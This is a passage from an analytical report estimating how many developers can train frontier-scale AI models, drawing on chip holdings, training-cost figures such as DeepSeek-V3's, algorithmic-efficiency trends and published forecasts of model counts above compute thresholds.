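There is hardly any data on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that level, and the largest training run it knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. The list of 33 models also gives a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, but the later table leaves that model's compute blank. By current estimates, only xAI has trained a model above 10^26, though the older, speculative figure would add Anthropic. Epoch AI had projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027, so either the projection was badly wrong or developers are not disclosing their largest runs.

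Developers' hardware suggests that they are not disclosing such models. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that the five best-equipped American developers were using in December 2025, in H100 equivalents.

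| Developer | Median estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

A 10^26 run would have taken about 5 per cent of even SpaceXAI's chips for three months, and less than 2 per cent of OpenAI's. Most of the developers' capacity does other work. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than to final training runs. But a 10^26 run needs so small a share that it would be surprising if any of the five had not made one by late 2026. Five is therefore a better estimate than one or two, although for three of the five it is based on their capacity,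 and no public figure confirms that they made such a run.

### Who has enough chips to join

Chip ownership also shows which organizations could train such models but haven't. Most of the world's AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about five million H100s, or a quarter of the world total. It reports that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

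Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. If Google's five million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's total, that total is about 20 million. The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, and Epoch AI likewise concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. On the assumptions above, the remaining 14 million could in principle support more than 400 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time.

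Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle therefore have ample hardware, but none of them has a model among the 33, although Epoch AI reviewed all of Microsoft's releases because of its hardware. Such companies are presumably held back by the cost, the shortage of people who know how to train such models, or the lack of a reason to compete with their own customers.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, less than any of the leading American hyperscalers, and their share has been falling. That is still about a million H100-equivalents, enough on paper for some 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP, but many companies share it and also need compute to serve users. After the launch of K3, Moonshot ran so short of compute that it had to pause new subscriptions, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips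 and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald and Fist, whom Epoch AI cites, estimate that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 chips in 2024. That is a significant number for a single developer but far too few to close the gap with the United States.

*The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives the United States about 75 per cent of frontier AI compute, China 15, the European Union less than 5 and everyone else 5, citing Epoch AI as a source. China's share is three times the figure above, possibly because MUFG used older data on large computing clusters. The lower figure comes from estimates of chip sales, which are more complete. In both estimates, no other country is close to the United States or China.

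One per cent of the world's chips is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, still six times what a 10^26 run needs. Several countries outside the United States and China may have that many in total, but they are usually spread across companies and data centres that don't work together, so training is more concentrated than chip ownership. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, added up the estimated training compute of notable models by country, using data up to August 2026, and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

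Individual sites are also large enough. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but at 40 per cent efficiency it could complete a 10^26 run in about five weeks. The run would probably take longer in practice, because Huawei's chips may be slower in real work than their rated speed.

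### Models that public counts miss

All these counts depend on what developers choose to announce. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* acknowledges that its database can only be as complete as the public information. A model that a company trains, uses internally and never mentions won't appear on a leaderboard or a download list. Rahman and colleagues said they did not know how many such models they had missed. They confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and found 86 more that might have passed that threshold, but they lacked the details to tell.

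Searching only in English also misses some models. Rahman and colleagues searched the news in 15 other languages, and their Chinese searches turned up many large models they had never heard of. The gap has probably narrowed for Chinese models, since their developers now attract worldwide attention, but it may remain for countries that get less coverage.

Military and intelligence agencies have stronger reasons for secrecy than companies do, and no public source shows whether any of them has trained a model at this scale. The equipment would not necessarily reveal such a run. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^25 FLOP over 90 days takes about 3,200 H100s. OpenAI's data centres draw about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the run would need roughly 3.5 megawatts, about a fiftieth of the power supplied to the computers at Horinger. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly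 from satellite images of its cooling equipment, but a site a fiftieth of the size would look like an ordinary data centre. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 35 megawatts and 32,000 chips, which would be harder to buy and install secretly.

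## What a frontier-scale training run costs

Companies such as Oracle have far more chips than a frontier run needs but no model on Epoch AI's list. Cost may be one reason. Published costs are hard to compare because some cover only the chip time for the successful final run, while others cover everything the developer spent. The difference is large enough to change how many organizations look able to compete.

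### What DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollars covers

The best-known cost figure is DeepSeek's for V3, a model it released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip time for each training stage in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour).

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
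| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. It counted the GPU-hours the run used, but assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a range of $1.50 to $3.00 for Chinese developers, at which the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

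The GPU-hours reported for V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million from V3's size, using standard rules for how much data and arithmetic such a model needs. This doesn't confirm the reported figure, because outsiders can check a published model's size but not how many tokens its developer trained it on.

DeepSeek states that the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. Because the figure is hours multiplied by a rental price, it also leaves out salaries, data collection and cleaning, and the purchase of the chips. Any failed attempt before the official run would be missing too, although DeepSeek reports that the official run never had to return to an earlier saved version. V3 also learned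 some of its reasoning from an early R1-series model, which the table does not list.

### What DeepSeek spent in all

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, tried to estimate the rest. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek's spending on GPUs at more than $500 million, its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, and the cost of operating them at $944 million. SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, also uses these chips for trading.

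The $1.6 billion is nearly 300 times the figure for V3, but the servers also handled other models, users' requests and High-Flyer's trading. A fairer comparison counts only V3's share of the hardware, a cluster of 2,048 chips. At SemiAnalysis's average of about $32,000 per chip, including the server around it, that cluster would cost about $65 million to buy, roughly 12 times the rental bill for V3.

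SemiAnalysis also suspected that DeepSeek had left the compute for R1, its reasoning model, out of the January 2025 paper to hide how many GPUs it had. DeepSeek later published the compute figure with the *Nature* version of the paper. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the work took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. About two-thirds went to R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. R1 itself took 512 chips for about 80 hours. The $294,000 is on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials on a smaller model.

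If the disclosure is accurate, R1 took far less compute than SemiAnalysis implied, and anyone with the right skills could have started from V3's published weights and paid only for the further training that turned V3 into R1.

### Amodei's reply

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei accepted the $5.6 million figure for the sake of argument but disputed commentators' comparison of it with American costs of billions of dollars. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, nine to twelve months earlier. He guessed that the cost of a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of another factor of two, so a cost of about one-eighth of Sonnet's would have been normal. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend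 at best".

An eighth of $45 million is $5.6 million, so V3 was on Amodei's trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, and behind it if Sonnet cost less. He didn't give the exact cost, and the factor of two is his own judgement. He also had an interest in the answer, as the head of a competitor arguing for tighter export controls. Still, the argument is sound in outline, and it gives little comfort to anyone who wants few developers to be able to train such models. If V3 had been a unique breakthrough, rivals might have struggled to repeat it. If it was an ordinary point on a falling curve, many others could get there within a year or two. (SemiAnalysis believes that DeepSeek also trained on data from OpenAI's models, a question Amodei set aside.)

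### Costs of later open models

Other developers have published chip time more often than dollar costs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects several of these figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B took 2.1 million H100-hours, or $4.2 million at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour. The Swiss model Apertus 70B took about 6 million hours on the newer H200, or at least $12 million at that rate. V3 has nearly ten times as many weights as Apertus but took less than half the chip time, partly because it uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, while Apertus uses all 70 billion. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model cost $0.53 million.

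Dollar figures for the newest open-weight models are scarcer. Reports in November 2025 put the cost of training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million. According to Yicai's *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, chief executive Yang Zhilin said this was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

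V3's cost allows a rough estimate for the 2026 models. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so at the same cost per operation a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $17 million and one of 10^26 would cost $170 million. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. V4-Pro's estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $16 million, and the 1.4 × 10^25 estimated for Kimi K3 in the previous section about $24 million. Both figures could be too low, because reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy than pre-training does and so costs more per operation. Even if the true costs are several times higher, money alone doesn't explain why only about a dozen developers have passed 10^25 FLOP.

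### Falling and rising costs

Amodei distinguishes the cost of matching a fixed level of capability, which falls quickly, from the cost of building the best model in the world, which keeps rising. His argument depends on this distinction, which much of the coverage of DeepSeek missed.

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They counted staff, energy and a share of the hardware's cost, based on how much of its useful life each run used. On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. Its other trends imply roughly the same rate, since the compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and chip performance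 per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year. At V3's cost per operation, Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $850 million.

Better algorithms haven't reduced this spending, because developers reinvest the savings. Amodei gives the example of an idea that halves the compute a model needs, so that a company can train a model able to do 60 per cent of some set of coding tasks for $50 million instead of $100 million. But a better model is worth so much more that the company still spends the full $100 million, or more, to train one. Anthropic's spending has followed this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though those sums also cover serving customers.

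### Why efficiency estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

Barnett's range for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability is wide partly because researchers have measured different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 review, lists three estimates at the low end. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall per year. Amodei guessed a fourfold yearly fall, and *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found a threefold one.

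The agreement between these three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI studied pre-training, mostly before reasoning models existed, and Amodei offered a guess. Gundlach and colleagues measured what users pay to run models, which fell five- to tenfold a year for a given benchmark score. They arrived at threefold a year by including only open models, where competition between hosts affects the trend less, and adjusting for falling hardware prices.

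The high estimate comes from Scher (2025), *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on Artificial Analysis's index. For each level of capability, he fitted a line to the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell. The median fall is 16-fold per year, and the average weighted by his confidence in each level is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

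Much of the difference is because Scher measured how cheaply followers can catch up. A developer who is catching up can train on data from stronger models, copy methods that have already worked, and use post-training techniques that an estimate of pre-training alone leaves out. Someone forecasting how fast the best models will improve would want a different number, probably a lower one.

Scher's method also has problems. The results for individual levels range from twofold a year to almost 30,000-fold, which suggests that a few unusual models can strongly affect a trend line. A critic commenting on his post suspected that the result came from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their capability, but withdrew the objection when Scher removed both models and the median stayed at 16-fold. Other objections are harder to answer. Later developers tune their models more closely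 to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use, so the fall in training compute overstates the saving. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold. The critic thought that was too high but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

As a simple check, the table of models in the definitions section shows that DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute 21 months later, a fall of nearly threefold a year, and scored seven points higher. The compute needed to match GPT-4 must therefore have fallen more than threefold a year. Single techniques contribute much less. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot matched a standard model with 20 per cent less training compute by changing how information passes between a network's layers, so a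 threefold yearly gain takes a steady supply of such ideas.

### One model's price over three years

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model today for $100 million. The table shows what an equally capable model would cost later if efficiency improved threefold or 60-fold a year, and what the newest frontier model would cost if costs kept growing at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 3.5-fold a year.

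| Years later | Equal model, 3-fold a year | Equal model, 60-fold a year | Newest frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $1.7 million | $350 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $28,000 | $1.2 billion |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $460 | $4.3 billion |

The numbers of organizations given here are rough guesses. Hundreds could pay $100 million for a run, since each of the world's 500 largest companies takes in more than $30 billion a year, and many governments could also find the money. A specialist developer would struggle to afford it. MiniMax spent about $141 million on computing for research and development in a year, and Z.ai spent about $216 million. Both could comfortably afford a $33 million run, and perhaps a thousand or more organizations could pay for one. At $11 million the number is probably several thousand, and at $3.7 million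 it is tens of thousands, including many universities and start-ups. If chips also continue to deliver 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, the slow rate brings the price down to about $1 million after three years.

At the fast rate, a 60-fold drop in cost each year, individuals could pay for a training run within two years. Extending that rate to three years gives a cost of $460, which isn't believable, so the rate shouldn't be extended that far. Most of Scher's trend lines cover two years or less, and some only a few months. A developer catching up can copy known methods only once, and then has to wait for new ones.

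After three years, the newest frontier model would cost more than 1,000 times as much as the equal model under the slow rate. Few organizations could afford $4.3 billion for one run, though it would be only about a tenth of what Anthropic currently spends on compute each year.

### Experiments and the price of entry

The prices in the table cover only the final run, but a developer also has to pay for the research that determines what to run. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the runs that produced released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu used the documents the companies filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and estimated the cost of each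 run from its FLOP.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments at different scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's final-run share is the least certain, because about 40 per cent of its estimated final-run spending went to one video model, and Denain and Wu could only guess how much compute that model used. Without it, the share drops to about 12 per cent. These are all shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more of the time, so they would make up a smaller share of the computation.

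If DeepSeek's ratio was in the same range, the computing behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million, excluding salaries. At the same ratios, the $11 million run in year two of the worked example would be part of a programme costing roughly $50 million to $115 million. Two years of efficiency gains at the slow rate would then only reduce the cost of the whole programme to about that of the original final run.

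A follower should need fewer experiments, since it can read what the leaders publish and avoid their dead ends, but the evidence for this is mixed. MiniMax's higher share for the final run fits the idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed ideas haven't eliminated either Chinese company's experiment costs, and that the leaders can borrow from smaller developers just as easily. Detailed recipes such as DeepSeek's probably help most when a newcomer wants to match an old model and doesn't need to sell a competitive product. Such a newcomer might pay a few times the cost of the final run, while a company trying to keep pace with the leaders should expect to pay five to ten times the cost of its final run.

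But a newcomer doesn't need to buy the hardware. MiniMax rents all the computing power it uses for research and development, and Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers.

### Training across many small sites

A newcomer wouldn't need a large cluster if developers could train a large model over many small groups of chips. The obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training thousands of chips work on the same model and combine their adjustments after every step. Fast links make this practical inside a data centre. V3 has 671 billion weights, so a full set of adjustments at one byte each comes to 671 gigabytes, which would take about an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit internet connection.

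Researchers reduce the traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then averaging the copies. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which usually wastes some compute. In the simplest version, each site must also hold the whole model. V3's weights alone would fill about nine H100s, and the records that training keeps for each weight take up several times more space, so a site would need at least a few dozen chips. This is why Barnett considers a memory limit as one response to small, unmonitored clusters.

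A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days in one building, and probably somewhat more computing if the chips are split into 100 groups of 32. Splitting them up saves little money, since Fattorini and colleagues estimate that the links between chips account for only 9 to 13 per cent of the cost of frontier models. The organizations that gain are those that already have enough chips in scattered places, such as a government whose universities and companies each own a few hundred, and those that want to hide a run. Barnett treats distributed training as one of the main ways a developer could get around a limit on large clusters, and suggests that internet providers might look for the data traffic it produces.

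Leading developers also gain from being able to join several large data centres together. The length of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a practical limit of around nine months in about 2027. Developers that want to keep scaling up after that will need more chips at once, and joining data centres is one way to get them.

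## Forecasts of how the number will grow

Falling costs let more organizations train a model of a given capability each year, but they aren't enough to predict how many will. In the spring of 2025, Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning both forecast how many models would pass each of several compute thresholds. They both used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, state of the art or historically important. Agreement between the two forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

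The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counts two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024.

### How Epoch AI's projection works

The projection has six inputs. Three determine the compute of each year's largest training run: spending on its hardware, computing power per dollar of hardware, and the length of the run. The other three describe the remaining models: how many notable ones appear each year, how many of those use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and how compute has varied across models in the past.

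Epoch AI first estimates the size of the largest run. It assumes about $3 billion of hardware at the beginning of 2025, a price of $24,000 to $48,000 for each H100 (including its share of servers and networking), and a run of 100 days. At $36,000 each, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If they average 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, they perform 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which is within a factor of two of the estimate for Grok-3. Epoch AI then assumes that spending grows about threefold a year, computing per dollar 1.3-fold and the length of the run 13 per cent. The largest run therefore grows about 4.4-fold a year, close to the historical 4.6-fold.

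The second step is comparing the other models with the largest. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024, measured how far each model lay above or below it, and rescaled the results so that the largest run equals 1. A few models are near 1 and many are far below it. Epoch AI then adjusts the top of this distribution until it contains the chosen number of models above 0.1.

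In the last step, the program draws as many models for each future year as Epoch AI expects to appear, multiplies each one's fraction by the compute of the largest run, and counts those above the threshold. If the largest run takes 10^27 FLOP, a model with a fraction of 0.2 takes 2 × 10^26 and passes a threshold of 10^26, while one with a fraction of 0.05 takes 5 × 10^25 and doesn't. The count grows faster over time because the largest run keeps growing while the threshold stays fixed, so a larger share of each year's models lands above it. In the median scenario, 10^26 FLOP is at the frontier in 2025 and average for a notable model by 2030.

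Epoch AI ran three scenarios, which differ in three of the inputs.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
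| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario continues existing trends, passing about 10 models by 2026 and 80 by 2028 before reaching 235. In the conservative scenario, progress is disappointing, companies finish the clusters they are already building, and only one or two developers keep paying for the largest runs. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy within a decade. The conservative and aggressive scenarios are plausible extremes chosen by judgement, so the range from 61 to 528 is not a confidence interval.

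Epoch AI also checked whether the world could power all these runs. The first version of its forecast needed too much electricity by 2030, so it cut the largest cluster in the median scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion. After that cut, training would still take around 50 gigawatts, half of what it expected all AI data centres to have. The aggressive scenario would need 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely.

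Epoch AI tested a simpler version of the method by giving it only data up to 2022 and comparing its predictions for 2024 with what happened. The predictions were off by an average of five models across four thresholds, or 8.5 with data only up to 2019. An error of five is small for a forecast of 80 models but large for a forecast of ten, such as the one for the first year above 10^26.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

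Kumar and Manning start from the world's total compute instead of the largest run. They assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40 per cent of it trains released models in 2025 and 2026, falling to 30 per cent afterwards. They split this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They draw models at random in each size range until its share of the compute is used up, and repeat the process 1,000 times. The table gives their medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

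| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Released that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The last row is almost flat because of how the method works. In the historical data, developers together spend about as much compute on models between 10 and 20 per cent of the largest run's size as on models between 90 and 100 per cent of it. Smaller models cost less each, so there are more of them. If *s* is the largest run's share of the year's training compute, adding up the models between a tenth of the largest size and the full size gives:

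number of models ≈ ln(10) ÷ *s* ≈ 2.3 ÷ *s*

Total compute does not appear in this formula, so the number stays the same however fast the industry grows. For every year from 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning draw *s* from the same range, centred on about 16 per cent, which gives 14 or 15 models. The flat forecast therefore rests mostly on an assumption about how concentrated training will be. If the largest run took 30 per cent of the compute, there would be about eight such models a year, and if it took 8 per cent there would be about 29.

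Their intervals contain every count they checked from 2020 to 2023. But they fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so this is a weaker test than Epoch AI's, which left the later years out of the fitting.

### The forecasts against 2026

Both forecasts of the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP look far too high on public evidence. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 was 24 models and Epoch AI's was about 30, but only two or three models have published compute estimates at that level. If the largest training run had kept growing 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, it would now be more than ten times the size of Grok 4's, which is still the largest known.

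Spending and hardware have grown roughly as forecast. Tripling $3 billion each year gives $27 billion at the start of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has already cost about $35 billion, although that may include buildings that Epoch AI's input leaves out. The site has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s and, at 40 per cent efficiency, could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks. Spending on this one site has therefore reached about the level at which the conservative scenario levels off.

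Part of the shortfall may be real, because developers found other uses for their chips. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, reports in late 2024 suggested that companies no longer saw enough return from larger pre-training runs, and the lukewarm reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 strengthened that view.

Lack of disclosure probably explains the rest. If each of the five American developers with ample hardware has trained two to four separate models above 10^26 since early 2025, the true total is between 10 and 20, in the lower part of both forecasts' ranges. Two to four each is a guess based on their release schedules and chip holdings, and the total could be below ten.

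At 10^25 FLOP, the record so far fits the forecast better. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models, 12 of which came out between January and May 2025. At that pace, the list would have reached about 79 by the end of 2026, close to Kumar and Manning's forecast of 77. The European Union's AI Office may have a better count, because providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

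### From models to developers

A forecast of 165 models could come from 15 developers or 60, because a few companies train many models each. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models Epoch AI counted. Epoch AI did not forecast the number of developers, but named doing so as a priority for future work.

Sorting the 33 models by release date shows how often a new model has meant a new developer.

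| Period | New models above 10^25 FLOP | From developers new to that level |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 | 17 | 8 |
| January to May 2025 | 12 | 1 (Huawei) |

Newcomers trained almost half of the models in 2024 and one in 12 in early 2025. Two more Chinese developers have probably crossed the threshold since then, and up to three others may have. If the total grew by about 46 models over that time, newcomers trained between 4 and 11 per cent of the added models. The number of models has kept rising mainly because the same companies keep releasing more.

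This suggests a simple conversion, starting from the 13 developers active at this level in late 2026:

developers at the end of 2028 = 13 + (newcomers' share × new models) − departures

Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies 88 new models between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The low ends of their intervals for those two dates differ by 52, and the high ends by 187. The next table ignores departures, which have been rare.

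| Newcomers' share of new models | 52 new models | 88 new models | 187 new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 16 | 17 | 22 |
| 10 per cent | 18 | 22 | 32 |
| 30 per cent | 29 | 39 | 69 |

The recent record supports the first two rows, so about 17 to 22 developers is a reasonable central estimate. The bottom row would require many companies to enter at once, as in 2024. Efficiency gains could cause this, but nothing in the past two years resembles it. The estimate excludes organizations that only post-train someone else's published model, because both forecasts count new training runs.

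The same method gives 8 to 11 developers above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, starting from today's estimate of five and adding 5 to 10 per cent of 57 new models. Developers have reached this level more slowly than they reached 10^25 FLOP. Eleven developers had passed the lower threshold 21 months after GPT-4 first did so. Grok-3 passed the higher one in February 2025, and 21 months later only about five developers, including xAI, had passed it or were likely to have done so.

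Dividing 15 models a year by two to four models per developer gives four to eight developers close to the largest run. The five American companies with the most chips fit that estimate. Legislators have also had to choose between counting models and counting developers. California's law regulates the "frontier developer", and the definition quoted by the California Department of Technology includes anyone who has begun training a model above 10^26 FLOP, so a company can count before it has released anything.

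### What would slow entry

Rising costs mainly limit who can keep training models near the size of the largest run. They do little to stop a newcomer from reaching a fixed compute threshold, which gets cheaper every year. Power shortages also mainly limit the largest runs. Fifty gigawatts of training demand could hold back the leaders in 2030, but a run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 3.5 megawatts.

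The leading developers could also buy up the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory used roughly another 15. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares may grow rapidly. But the world's total is also growing, by a factor of about 2.25 a year in the supply forecast that Kumar and Manning use. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so two years of that growth would bring it to about 100 million. Even if the five leaders took 60 per cent, everyone else would have 40 million, roughly three to three and a half times as many as at the end of 2025.

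Export controls matter more for China, where the recent newcomers come from, but some chips get past them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that smuggling could explain. At about $32,000 per chip with its server, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 100,000 chips. If many buyers shared them, the chips would do more to help newcomers reach 10^25 FLOP than to help anyone catch the leaders.

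Mergers reduce the number of developers without removing their skills. Kumar and Manning point out that regulation could also slow entry by making it less attractive to release models above a legal threshold. Some developers might respond by training models just below the threshold.

### What would speed it up

Neither forecast accounts for better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. Roughly 17 to 22 developers, the range from the conversion, could then match what about five can train today. If the compute needed falls faster, developers using well below 10^25 FLOP could match it too, and a count based on that threshold would miss them.

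Cheaper chips have a smaller effect. Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, and at that rate the hardware cost of a given training run takes more than two and a half years to halve. AI systems that do much of the engineering could matter more, since they would help organizations that have the money and chips but not the staff.

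## Skilled people and unwritten know-how as a limit

Money and chips may not be enough to train a frontier model, because large training runs also take know-how that people acquire mainly by working on them. If very few people have this know-how, the number of capable developers depends on how many teams those people can staff, and cheaper chips will add few new developers. A weaker claim is that newcomers without it waste time and money but eventually succeed. The history of nuclear weapons offers evidence for both claims.

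### What nuclear weapons designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that a weapons programme depends on skills that its documents leave out. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down, copy and send, from tacit knowledge, which "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. People learn tacit knowledge by working alongside someone who has it, or by trial and error. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they gave the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain.

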